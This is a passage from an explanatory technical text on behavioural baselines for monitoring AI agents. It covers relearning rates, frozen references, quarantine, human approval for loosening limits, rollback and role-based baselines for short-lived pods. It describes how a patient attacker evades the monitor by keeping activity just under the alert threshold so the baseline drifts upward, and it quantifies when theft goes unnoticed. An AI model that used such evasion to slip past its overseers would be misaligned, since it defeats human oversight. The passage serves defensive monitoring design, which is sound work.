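One update removed over 90% of the false alarms on devices B and C. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold while the statistical test detected no shift. A team should therefore track how many alerts its reviewers dismiss as well as running a drift test.

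### Relearning too slowly or too fast

Even a team that can explain most changes has to decide how quickly the baseline should follow them. Suppose the shop records how many orders the agent opens each week for a certain employee, normally 100. It raises an alert if the number reaches twice the baseline, which it updates every week:

new baseline = (1 − w) × old baseline + w × this week's number

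The weight w controls how fast the monitor updates the baseline. The table compares two cases. In one, the employee moves to a job that requires opening 1,000 orders a week. In the other, an attacker with the employee's password opens just under twice the baseline number of orders every week, so the baseline keeps growing without an alert.

| | Slow learning, w = 0.1 | Fast learning, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
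| Weeks of false alarms after the job change | 6 | 1 |
| Week in which the attacker can open 10,000 orders unnoticed | 43rd | 11th |

No value of w solves both problems. Slow learning wears out the analysts, while fast learning helps a patient attacker.

A baseline that updates quickly also adapts to changes that don't last. In the login records that Han and colleagues studied, one user could sign in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A baseline rebuilt in the third week would have been far too permissive two weeks later.

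### A policy for relearning

The shop can limit the attacker by keeping a frozen reference alongside the moving baseline. This reference is a copy of the baseline from a period that people have checked. Suppose the shop also raises an alert whenever the employee's weekly number exceeds 500, which is five times the frozen value. The patient attacker then triggers an alert in the fourth week with fast learning and in the eleventh with slow learning. An attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, so the frozen reference limits the theft but doesn't prevent it. Someone also has to renew the reference when the employee's job really does change.

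Flagged sessions should stay in quarantine, outside the training data, until someone has reviewed them, but the harmless ones must then go back in. Suppose the monitor is retrained every month on only the sessions it didn't flag, with the new threshold set to flag 1% of them. Each round excludes more normal use, and after twelve rounds the monitor flags about 12% of harmless sessions instead of 1%. If analysts review only a random tenth of the flagged sessions, each one they clear should count ten times in the new training data. Quarantine alone doesn't stop a patient attacker whose sessions never raise an alert.

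Marín and Chaudhary argue that automatic adjustments should only make a monitor stricter, because an attacker could otherwise manipulate it into relaxing its limits. This is sensible for security, but harmless drift would then cause more and more false alarms. A workable compromise is to let the software tighten limits but allow only a person to loosen them. That person should approve or reject a description of the change, such as "returns may now call create_return", because reviewing sessions one by one makes it easy to miss what they have in common.

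When a release is planned, the shop can start learning a new baseline before the change causes false alarms. Before a new model or prompt goes live, the developers can replay stored requests in a test copy of the shop and record the new traces. They can then send 5% of live traffic to the new version. At 10,000 sessions a day, that produces 3,000 sessions in six days, enough for a first baseline. The old version keeps its own baseline meanwhile. If the new version behaves in a way the release doesn't explain, only 5% of sessions are exposed.

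The shop should also save every version of the baseline, along with the IDs of the sessions that went into it, so that it can roll back. If an analyst discovers in June that an attack began in April, the team can return to the March baseline, add the later sessions that weren't part of the attack and rescore all sessions since April. This is harder with a system like *TraceAegis*, which never removes a relation it has learned.

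Finally, a baseline needs defined expiry conditions and an owner. Richard and colleagues recommend both for test evidence that may no longer describe a system in use. The shop's baseline could expire when the model changes, when tool coverage for any task drops below 90%, or after three months. The 90% and the three months are starting points to adjust, since nobody has established the best values.

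### Agents that exist for only a few hours

Some vendors argue that AI agents change too quickly for any baseline. Ben Naim (2026), in *Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data*, makes this case for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in disposable units called pods. A typical monitor needs 24 hours to learn what is normal, but Kubernetes may replace a pod after only four hours, in which case the monitor would never finish learning.

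The arithmetic is right if every pod has its own baseline. If the shop runs one pod at a time and has 400 sessions a day, each pod handles about 67. That is far fewer than the 3,000 sessions needed for a good chance of recording a harmless pattern that occurs once in a thousand sessions.

Both Ben Naim and Hirschberg propose attaching the baseline to the Deployment instead of to an individual pod. The Deployment is the Kubernetes object that defines which program the pods run. More generally, the baseline can belong to the agent's role, such as answering customers. The shop's support role collects 3,000 sessions in seven and a half days, however many pods start or stop, and a new pod can use that history immediately. The monitor still scores each session separately, so normal sessions in other pods don't hide a hijacked one.

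A role's history is useful only while the role's behaviour stays the same, so Hirschberg goes too far in concluding that the convergence problem disappears. If the developers change the prompt or the model every two days, each version has only 800 sessions, and there is a 45% chance that none contains the one-in-a-thousand pattern. Frequent releases are a more serious obstacle than short-lived pods. As with Maggi and colleagues' websites, the shop can relearn just the behaviour that a release affects. A new prompt may change the order of calls, but the agent's permissions and the places it sends data should stay the same, so the monitor can keep years of history for those.

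Ben Naim also claims that ARMO's approach works from the first action of the first pod in a new Deployment, but in his example the monitor detects the attack partly because the Deployment has weeks of history, which a new one would lack.

Older research on websites suggests a partial remedy. *Effective Anomaly Detection with Scarce Training Data* (Robertson, Maggi and colleagues, 2010) notes that a detector may have too little data to learn the parts of a site that visitors use far less than others. The system described in *Detecting and Preventing Attacks Against Web Applications* fills such gaps with well-trained profiles from other applications. The shop could do the same for a new returns agent by borrowing the support agent's profile of the tools they share, such as read_order. Borrowed profiles may fit badly, so the returns agent still needs the fixed rules of a learning period.

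When a program creates an agent for a single job, the detector can also use the baseline for the agent's role, if the program records that role when it creates the agent. As with task types, an attacker must not be able to choose the role. Role baselines work best when the roles are narrow. If the company gives a thousand different jobs the role "general assistant", the baseline will have plenty of sessions, but very little behavior will count as abnormal.
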